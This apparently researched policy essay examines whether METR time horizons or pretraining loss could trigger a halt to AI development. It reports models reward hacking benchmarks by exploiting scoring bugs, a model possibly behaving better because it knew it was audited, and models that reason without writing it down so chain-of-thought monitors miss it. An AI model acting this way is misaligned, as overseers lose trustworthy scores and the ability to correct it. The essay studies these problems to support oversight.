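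An AI's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it can work alone, as people often assume. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. The 50 per cent success rate is an average, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, because people could share them out.

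### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues plotted horizons against release dates and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days (95 per cent confidence interval 166 to 240 days). They saw signs of faster growth from 2024.

METR (2026) released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. It had 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 of them were at least eight hours long, up from 14. On the new tasks, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, compared with 165 and 109 days on the old tasks. The doubling time since 2019 was still about 196 days, although METR had not re-tested the oldest models. Part of the apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent.

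On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, which is about a third of a doubling. The first four values below date from January, so they do not include the correction.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
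| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Its next general update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026, and the full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI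 Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These two figures are less secure than the ones in the table because Faisal was relaying a report in The Information.

### A halt at one working month

Kwa and colleagues forecast that AI would be able to complete tasks that take a month of work, which they took to be 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. One month is a round number that could serve as a trigger, but they did not suggest halting development at that point. The Statement on Superintelligence, the treaty drafts by Miotti and MIRI, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and OpenAI's November proposal do not set a number of hours either.

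Suppose that states and developers had adopted 167 hours as their trigger in the spring of 2026, when the best estimate was 16 hours. Reaching it would take log₂(167 ÷ 16), or 3.4, more doublings, which is about 10 months at 89 days each and about 13.5 at four months each. Counting from March 2026, a model would reach 167 hours between January and the end of April 2027. The November figures give a similar date. Going from a 40-hour week to 167 hours takes 2.1 doublings, or a little over seven months at 3.6 months each. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, a model would reach 167 hours in mid-April 2027. Both dates are more than a year before the earliest one that Kwa and colleagues forecast, so preparations planned around the 2025 trend would come too late.

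The uncertainty about Mythos Preview's horizon matters as much as the choice of doubling time.

| Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | Wait at 89 days each | Wait at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours (low end) | 4.3 | 12.6 months | 17.2 months |
| 16 hours (best estimate) | 3.4 | 9.9 months | 13.5 months |
| 55 hours (high end) | 1.6 | 4.7 months | 6.4 months |

The two ends are 2.7 doublings apart, or about 11 months at the slower pace. At that pace, the crossing would have come in September 2026 based on the high end, and would come in August 2027 based on the low end.

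The parties would therefore have to specify which end of the interval triggers the halt. If later estimates are proportionally as uncertain as the one for Mythos Preview, a halt triggered when the high end reached 167 hours would begin when the best estimate was only 49 hours, not far above where Astra seems to be. Waiting until the low end reached 167 hours would delay the halt until the best estimate was 314 hours. A developer that wanted to continue would ask for the later trigger, and a cautious state for the earlier one.

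These dates also assume a steady pace. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026), written after the January release, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. That slowdown has not appeared so far, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still the tenfold yearly rate in the title.

Growth could also speed up if AI helps build its successors. On 5 November METR reported that development at Anthropic, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, the 3.4 doublings would take less than seven months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence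 in that report, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Some of the speed-up may already be included in the 3.6-month figure, in which case counting it again would make the projected date too early.

### Half the time, or four times in five?

The 50 per cent success rate is a convention. Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons at 80 per cent and found them four to six times shorter, although they grew at about the same pace. A trigger of 167 hours at 80 per cent would begin a halt only when the 50 per cent horizon had reached roughly 670 to 1,000 hours. If horizons double every four months, that is 8 to 10 months later than the same trigger at 50 per cent. Parties to an agreement that said "one working month" without the rate could disagree by that long about when the halt should begin.

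METR does not report horizons at 99 per cent reliability, because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result. Under the formula, with the β of 0.86 used earlier, a model with a one-month horizon would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to about 48 minutes, if the curve held that far out.

The right success rate depends on what the parties fear. A company replacing an employee needs reliability, but someone who can attempt a cyberattack many times does not, and neither does an AI trying to escape its containment if failed attempts go unnoticed. A halt meant to prevent such events should use 50 per cent or even less. The usual objection, that 50 per cent is too low a standard for useful work, does not apply to such a halt. Marcus raised that objection to the original chart in 2025 in *The latest AI scaling graph*, where he also questioned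 whether human time is a sensible measure of a problem's difficulty.

### Whose month?

The people METR timed were skilled but new to each project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and warns that its times probably overestimate how long a professional would need to do the same work in an ordinary job. In a small test on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it, and the AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times implied. On that evidence, work that takes a newcomer a month (167 hours) could take an insider only 9 to 33 hours. Basing a 167-hour trigger on insiders' times instead of newcomers' would delay it by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings in task length, or 9 to 17 months if each doubling takes four months.

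METR also bases its human completion times only on successful attempts. For the longer tasks in the 2025 paper, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, so the times exclude almost half of the attempts and describe only the people who were able to finish.

A tenfold increase in a task's length may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* re-analysed 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost evenly elsewhere, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models' time horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and the reasoning models that followed, so some of the fastest growth on METR's chart may have been the easiest to achieve.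 The results suggest that time horizons are a more reliable measure above 30 minutes, where a halt would be set, but METR's suite has few tasks long enough to test them there.

### Too few long tasks

Measuring a model's time horizon requires both tasks it usually completes and tasks it usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the interval around its estimate stretched from 5 to 66 hours. Its 12-hour estimate was double that of a model released two months earlier, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether this apparent jump was real or a statistical accident. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

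Most of the human completion times for long tasks are estimates. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Timing people on tasks near a 167-hour trigger would be slow and expensive. Thirty such tasks with three people on each would take about 15,000 hours of skilled work, about six times the 2,529 hours behind the whole 2025 paper, and some of the people would fail. Some tasks would also have to run well beyond 167 hours, or the test could not distinguish a model just over the trigger from one far past it.

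With so few tasks, the choice of each one matters. *How to game the METR plot* argues that, because of the assumed logistic curve, a new model that solves just one more task is almost certain to continue the straight line on the chart. If that's right, a regular trend is weaker evidence of regular progress than it looks, and a developer near a trigger could affect the verdict by training its model more, or less, on a few kinds of work. METR keeps its tasks private, which stops developers from training on the exact questions but not on similar ones.

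The January revision illustrates how much a change of tasks can alter an estimate. GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. At one doubling every four months, that is equivalent to two and a half months of progress. Changes to the testing software make smaller differences. When METR ran the same tasks on a new system, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate rose from 122 to 164 minutes and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. All of these changes lie within the published intervals, which is a good defence in research, but a developer whose model crossed the threshold because of a new set of tasks would object.

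### When a model cheats

Some models reach a passing score without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a bug in the scoring program. METR searches the runs for such reward hacks with software and by hand, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. It has also removed or rewritten tasks that were easy to cheat on. By mid-2026 the strongest models either exceeded the range the benchmark can measure or undermined it by cheating, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

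GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR assessed in June 2026, is the extreme case. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, though METR did not regard the figures as robust. The gap is at least 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. A trigger of one working month falls between the two figures, so the same runs would have started a halt only if cheating counted as success.

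Neither rule is satisfactory, because a run in which a model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the work honestly. Counting cheating as failure also gives a lower score to a model that cheats more, which is backwards if the parties are worried about systems that get past their controls. Counting it as success makes the score a measure of how badly the tasks were written. A cautious rule would treat the model as over the threshold until testers had fixed the tasks and run it again, which would give the developer a reason to train the model not to cheat before the test. METR says that an evaluation takes at least one or two weeks even without such problems.

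### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences from real work that METR acknowledges: the tasks seldom call for value judgements, involve no other agents, and rarely limit resources or punish mistakes. He thinks it is hard to say what we can learn of substance from the benchmark. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both. METR also cautions that its suite is almost entirely software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and that time horizons probably differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

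In its November update, METR tested models on some of the missing work. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, who doubts that AGI would be a milestone, welcomed the change and said the results did not surprise him.

Developers' own records are the best check on the benchmark, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, uses them to argue that the chart misleads. He compares the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, and finds that METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as the figure inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The OpenAI figures come from its agents' work on real research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports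 that agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

METR's formula gives a rough horizon from these figures. If the two groups of tasks typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50 per cent horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Two groups are very little data for fitting a curve, and the 80 per cent values are far below the length of the shortest tasks in the data. Even so, the estimates are consistent with Naam's claim that reliable performance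 on real work grew much more slowly than the forecasts, and they cast doubt on METR's expectation that horizons at every success rate will grow at a similar pace.

The gap at 50 per cent may be less damning than Naam suggests. A working week is about 18 times as long as two and a quarter hours. If OpenAI's estimates of human time refer to its own researchers, who know the code, and METR's to newcomers, the choice of people alone could produce a factor of 5 to 18. The benchmark would then be roughly right about ability but would express it in the longer times that newcomers need. It would still be a poor guide to work without clear success criteria. For a halt, that weakness matters most if the feared ability is choosing research directions without human help, and least if it is cyberattacks, which resemble METR's tasks and whose success anyone can check.

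### Why anyone would still use it

Time horizons measure AI capability in hours of human work, and a legislator who has never seen a benchmark can picture a month-long project more easily than an Epoch Capabilities Index of 170. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a researcher who had joined METR, calls time horizons the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive. The researcher's 14 January predictions for software engineering in 2026 looked much too conservative within weeks.

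Task length also remains a usable measure after ordinary benchmarks have saturated. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that rating tasks by how long they take humans lets researchers place a test easy enough for GPT-2 and one hard enough for Claude 3.7 on the same scale. In principle, a treaty could keep the same threshold while testers added harder tasks, although existing models' measured task lengths changed when testers did this in the January revision.

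Kwa and colleagues wrote that even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead to agents that could do a large share of days-long or weeks-long software tasks within a decade. In an exponential trend, a tenfold error amounts to 3.3 doublings, or nearly two years at the pace they had measured and about one year at the pace of late 2026. That error is tolerable in a ten-year forecast but harder to accept in a trigger for a halt, since a year is long enough for several new generations of models.

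They are also more confident in the slope of the trend than in the horizon of any one model, because errors in the measurement affect all models alike. If the tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope is largely unaffected. A trigger would depend on the horizon of a particular model, where the measure is least reliable.

Parties could reduce the effect of the shared errors by setting the threshold as a ratio. They might agree to halt when a new model's horizon was, say, four times that of a named existing model, with the same people testing both on the same tasks and with equal effort at elicitation. An unusually easy set of tasks would then lengthen both horizons and leave the ratio largely unchanged. The ratio would not be useful if the new model solved every task in the set or cheated on many of them. It would also lose the main advantage of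 a threshold in hours, because a multiple of an older model's score is harder to explain to a legislature than a month of someone's work.

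## Can a model's prediction error serve as the trigger?

Time horizons become unreliable when testers run out of long tasks, but measuring pretraining loss, a base model's average error in predicting unseen text, requires only text. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use pretraining loss as a basis for shared limits. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with his company's figures and three objections.

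### How to calculate the error

Before each token in a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The tester looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each of these probabilities and averages the results:

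L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens that appeared. L is the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity, and perplexity is e^L.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short passage probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.105, 0.223, 0.693 and 2.303, which average 0.83. The perplexity is e^0.83, or about 2.3, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. The fourth token accounts for more than two-thirds of the total error.

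Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, because a model that predicts text well can also store it in less space by using short codes for the tokens it expects. Lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 reduces the storage needed from about 1.31 bits per token to about 1.10, a saving of 16 per cent.

If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, as Raschka's explanation implies, they convert as follows. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

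| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| OpenAI's internal model of November 2026 | 0.73 | 2.1 | 48% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50 to 51% |

These small differences add up over a long text. A model with a prediction error of 0.76 gives a typical 100-token passage about three million times the probability that a model with an error of 0.91 gives it.

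### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki argues that prediction error has tracked a wide range of abilities. GPT-2 set a record on the text collections of its time and could write coherent paragraphs. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, and GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year when it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Important results then began to appear one after another.

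He thinks something similar could happen in AI research. By 2027, models might produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. He attributes most of the steep fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. Once people did very little of the research, measures of how much they did would stop being informative, but the loss would still measure how good the resulting models were.

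He therefore proposes common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Each limit would come with a concrete milestone for lifting it, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Used alone, such a limit would halt only pretraining.

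A loss of 0.68 to 0.70 is an obvious first limit, although Pachocki does not say so. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's reply, gives the loss of OpenAI's unreleased November model as 0.732. If the loss kept falling at the 0.156 a year that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured, OpenAI would reach 0.70 around early February 2027 and 0.68 around late March.

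Developers can track the loss during pretraining, and testers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. A company could stop a run as the loss approached the limit, whereas most capability tests need a finished model.

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of the measure:

- Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
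- It does not register advances made outside pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss that is possible. Text is never perfectly predictable, so the floor is above zero.

Because loss isn't linked to tasks, it is hard to choose a number for the trigger. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI knows that mathematical breakthroughs came at a loss of about 0.76 only because it reached that loss. Pachocki is extrapolating from recent progress when he discusses losses of 0.68 to 0.70.

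The right spacing between successive limits depends on the floor, which is unknown. If the floor on OpenAI's test data were 0.60, going from 0.91 to 0.85 would remove 19 per cent of the avoidable error, and going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 per cent. If the floor were 0.30, the same two steps would remove 10 and 13 per cent. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so equally spaced limits would allow larger and larger leaps.

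Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and hoped the field would agree on common limits. He thought discussing perplexity could also advance the safety standards that companies had promised in the White House accord to establish. Cotra, of METR, called perplexity a natural metric for limits in many possible schemes. By 4 December, Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), a Hungarian summary of reporting by Axios, described perplexity as part of a possible common yardstick.

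### Whose text, and whose tokens?

Pachocki reported the loss on OpenAI's own code, which was held out of the training data, because the company now relies on that measurement most to judge its pretraining. He concedes that code would be a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data, and that this shows how much the choice of data matters. Raschka expects that some future gains in pretraining may come from choices such as how much code to include in the training data. A company that added more code would probably do better on OpenAI's test even if its model had not improved at anything else.

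OpenAI's rivals can't run the test because they don't have its code, and OpenAI could not fairly use the test to judge their models. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think a reasonable third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for all the leading companies. That seems right about the dataset, but the third party would also need access to each company's base models, which developers usually keep private. It would also have to keep the dataset secret so that nobody trained on it.

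Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, are another obstacle. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.90 per token on a text of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 900. A new tokenizer with longer tokens might split the same text into 900 tokens. A model that predicted the text equally well would then have an average loss of 1.00. If OpenAI did not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o, its chart may understate the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Parties to an agreement could avoid the problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

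The two published curves use such different scales that they can't be compared directly. Anthropic's loss was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.225 for its best internal model in November 2026, while OpenAI's was about 0.91 and 0.732 at similar dates. Claude 1 was not far better than every model OpenAI has made since, although a direct comparison of these losses would imply that it was.

Mowshowitz is not troubled by this at first, because he cares most about how the loss changes within one company's family of models. That is enough for tracking progress, but not for setting a shared limit. Suppose each company agreed not to go more than a fifth below the loss of its own March 2023 model. Anthropic's limit would be 0.250, which it reached in April 2026 with Mythos Preview. OpenAI's would be about 0.728, which even its November internal model had not quite reached. On Anthropic's own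 capability index, Fable 5, a Claude model with a loss of 0.250, scores 169.9, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. The limit would have stopped Anthropic at a lower capability than it allowed OpenAI, only because the two companies started from different losses.

The shape of OpenAI's curve is also disputed. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that it may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. For example, newer models may have trained on code resembling the test files, since programmers often copy and adapt code. Their predictions would then improve more on that sample than on other text.

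Anthropic's figures are some evidence against a pure artefact, because they come from another company with other data and its loss also fell faster in 2026. It fell by about 0.02 a year from March 2023 to April 2026, and by about 0.04 a year from then until November, counting the internal models. But that is only a doubling, compared with the sevenfold increase that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found at OpenAI. According to 机器之心, METR put the likely range for OpenAI at 4 to 10 times and found no comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Either a given drop in loss now brings a smaller gain in measured ability than it used to, or the benchmarks are missing some of the gain, or Ord is partly right. Testing the same models on a larger and more varied collection of text would help to decide between these explanations.

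### What the loss leaves out

Kaplan's first objection is that the loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. He supports it with scores from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Anthropic uses Epoch AI's method but adds many of its own benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public index, and outsiders can't reproduce them. The figures come from 机器之心's report, and the losses are comparable only within each company.

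| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

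A loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. At Anthropic, the index rose by 10.5 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet while the loss did not change. The relationship between loss and the index also varies among more recent models. The loss fell by 0.002 from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and by 0.011 from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, but the index rose by nearly 5 points each time.

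The comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 is a weaker objection if the limit is meant to restrict what a model could become. OpenAI gave o3 extensive reasoning training and released GPT-4.5 without it. If OpenAI had given GPT-4.5, the better base model, the same training, it might well have beaten o3. If Pachocki is right that post-training mostly elicits abilities a base model already has, it makes sense to stop the model with more potential first, even though it is weaker when tested.

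This defence works only if the potential of existing base models is tolerable. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher relatively efficiently. Such a system could most likely build smarter successors without breaching the limit. If so, a cap on the loss would come too late to prevent what both companies say they fear most, AI improving itself without human oversight.

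The objection to relying on pretraining alone predates the proposal to use prediction error as a trigger. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) wrote that planned laws on frontier AI largely assumed that larger-scale pretraining was the path to more capable systems, just as companies were turning to reasoning done while a model is in use. He also cited growing evidence that pretraining might be hitting a wall. The 2026 curves are evidence against a wall, but they don't weaken his point about laws that look at only one stage. Mowshowitz likewise thinks that a measure of pretraining alone misses at least half the picture.

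### Making a model look worse

Developers have competed for years to lower the loss, and Pachocki counts it in the measure's favour that lowering it has kept delivering gains under so much effort. A limit would reverse the incentive, because a developer near it would want a higher loss. The long record is not evidence of how the measure behaves when developers are trying to push the loss up.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could raise the loss with almost no downside. He gives several ways to do it that need not make the model weaker after reinforcement learning. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the final loss, and they could change how they do this. They could add other training objectives alongside next-token prediction, or switch to methods such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once.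 They could even format the test text slightly differently from the training text.

A worse pretraining loss does a developer no commercial harm, because customers don't choose a model by that figure and employees don't use it in their work. To get a lower score on an index of finished abilities, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result, and Kaplan thinks auditors would catch the lie more easily. He argues that ordinary, defensible choices would drift in the direction the limit rewarded, and he does not accuse anyone of planning to cheat.

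The AI Futures analysis gives the extreme case of a model that assigns a probability of zero to any token containing a Z. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes the model's loss infinite, however capable it is otherwise. Auditors would notice that at once, but a milder version would also hide the model's ability. Suppose one token in a hundred contains a Z and the model gives each of these a probability of one in a million. The loss on each Z token is then 13.8. If the model averages 0.70 on all other tokens, its overall loss is 0.83, which would make a model in Pachocki's range of expected new abilities look weaker than OpenAI's recent releases.

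Larsen, Lifland and Westover suggest that competent auditors read the pretraining code and datasets, and run a short training pass of their own to recover abilities the company has hidden. A little training on ordinary text would probably teach the model to use Z again and undo a mismatch in formatting. They are less sure about cases where honest people could disagree over whether a developer was gaming the limit. A company might train its models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps in the middle of a text, because that worked better. It might also adopt an unusual tokenizer, or include data that worsened the loss in a way that a short training pass could not easily reverse. In each case the auditors would have to judge the company's reasons, which a numerical limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

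### Would developers turn to riskier training?

Kaplan's third objection is more serious, because it implies that a limit on the loss could do harm. He expects that developers who could no longer improve their base models would take smaller, cheaper ones and apply much more intensive reinforcement learning to them. They might also move some ordinary next-token training into that later stage, where the limit would not apply.

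Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings in which software rewards a model for success. If an environment rewards the wrong thing, intensive training teaches the model to pursue the reward by bad means. 机器之心 reports that some recent incidents of misbehaviour have been linked to faulty environments. Kaplan contrasts this with pretraining, which has a single simple objective, and says several generations of Claude suggest that better base models generalise more easily from alignment training.

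As evidence, he published scores from an automated audit of four models that entered post-training at about the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67.

Kaplan calls this preliminary and points out that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it was being audited. The comparison is also limited because it sets stronger base models against weaker ones after similar post-training, whereas under a limit developers would choose between a strong base model with moderate reinforcement learning and a weak one with a great deal of it. Developers could test that choice directly by building a model each way, with equal final ability, and auditing both.

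Kaplan acknowledges that better pretraining could make models harder to monitor. Monitors that read a model's chain of thought catch misbehaviour only if the model reasons there. OpenAI has found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, and has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is somewhat harder to read than before. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought on request. Kaplan answers that monitor models will also improve with pretraining, and judges that capping pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning uncapped is the greater danger.

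His answer assumes that the monitors improve at least as much as the models they watch. Even a very capable monitor can't read reasoning that a model never writes down, so it would have to infer it from the model's behavior. Pachocki's milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, is meant to address this problem. The two scientists therefore disagree less about the dangers than about whether monitors or models improve faster, and neither company has published data that would settle the question.

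### An imperfect limit or none

On 30 November, Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to publish its own figures, and to explain why if it thought perplexity was a poor metric. Kaplan did both four days later. He still values the loss as a research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be, and would keep it as an early warning alongside other measures.

Larsen and colleagues, who published two days before Kaplan, considered a simple version of the proposal, in which companies stop training models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They concluded that this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down. They are not much concerned about the missing link to tasks or the unknown floor, because those problems affect when to apply a limit, and they believe it is already time to apply one.

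Their main additional worry is what they call overhang. Under a limit, researchers could still discover better training methods, and the company would hold them in reserve. Others might steal the methods or learn of them through leaks. If the parties lifted the limit or one of them broke it, progress could catch up quickly. Suppose a limit held OpenAI at 0.73 for six months while its research continued at the recent pace of 0.156 a year. When the limit ended, OpenAI could train a model at about 0.65, skipping the whole range from 0.68 to 0.70. The real jump would probably be smaller, since researchers can't fully test new methods without large training runs.

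Measures other than limits on the loss can also create overhang. A company that moved its computers from capability research to safety could move them back, and a company that delayed its releases would have stronger models ready to release. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a cap on perplexity creates somewhat less overhang than a cap on ability in general, because developers could keep using their post-training discoveries. They would favour the proposal much more if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

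Even without that, they argue that a delay is worthwhile unless the later rush does more harm than the extra time did good. They expect people to notice flagrant gaming and to tighten the standard over time. They see the omission of post-training as a reason to add more limits, which would be easier once companies had accepted a first one. Their support depends on having a reasonable third party to judge compliance, and Pachocki's essay does not name one.

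Kaplan's third objection bears on this reasoning more than the other two do, because Larsen, Lifland and Westover treat the neglect of post-training as a gap to fill later. If a cap drives companies into more dangerous training in the meantime, it matters which limit comes first. The three authors do consider one way a partial limit could backfire, by crowding out better rules, but they judge that the benefit of establishing a real standard most likely outweighs this. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" would allow the parties to adopt a limit on post-training at the same time, but he does not specify one.

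## How far ahead of the feared capability must the line be drawn?

A capability threshold must be lower than the capability people fear, because developers keep building while the parties test a model, agree on the result and order a halt. The margin must cover capability gains during that delay, measurement errors, and any abilities people later draw out of a model already tested.

### Where the months go

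Outside estimates usually put the largest training runs at three to four months, according to the LessWrong user gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*. Post-training follows, and companies may then use a model themselves for months before selling it. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei said it probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. METR tested an early version in March but did not add it to its public chart until May. A government that relied on the chart would have learned of the model's abilities about three months after Anthropic had the model.

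The gap was still there at the end of the year. 机器之心 gives these figures from Anthropic's published curves, where AECI is the company's internal capability index:

| Anthropic model | Month (2026) | Pretraining loss | AECI | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 | No |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 | Yes |
| Internal model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 | No |
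| Fable 5.2 | November | 0.237 | 179.4 | Yes |
| Internal model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 | No |

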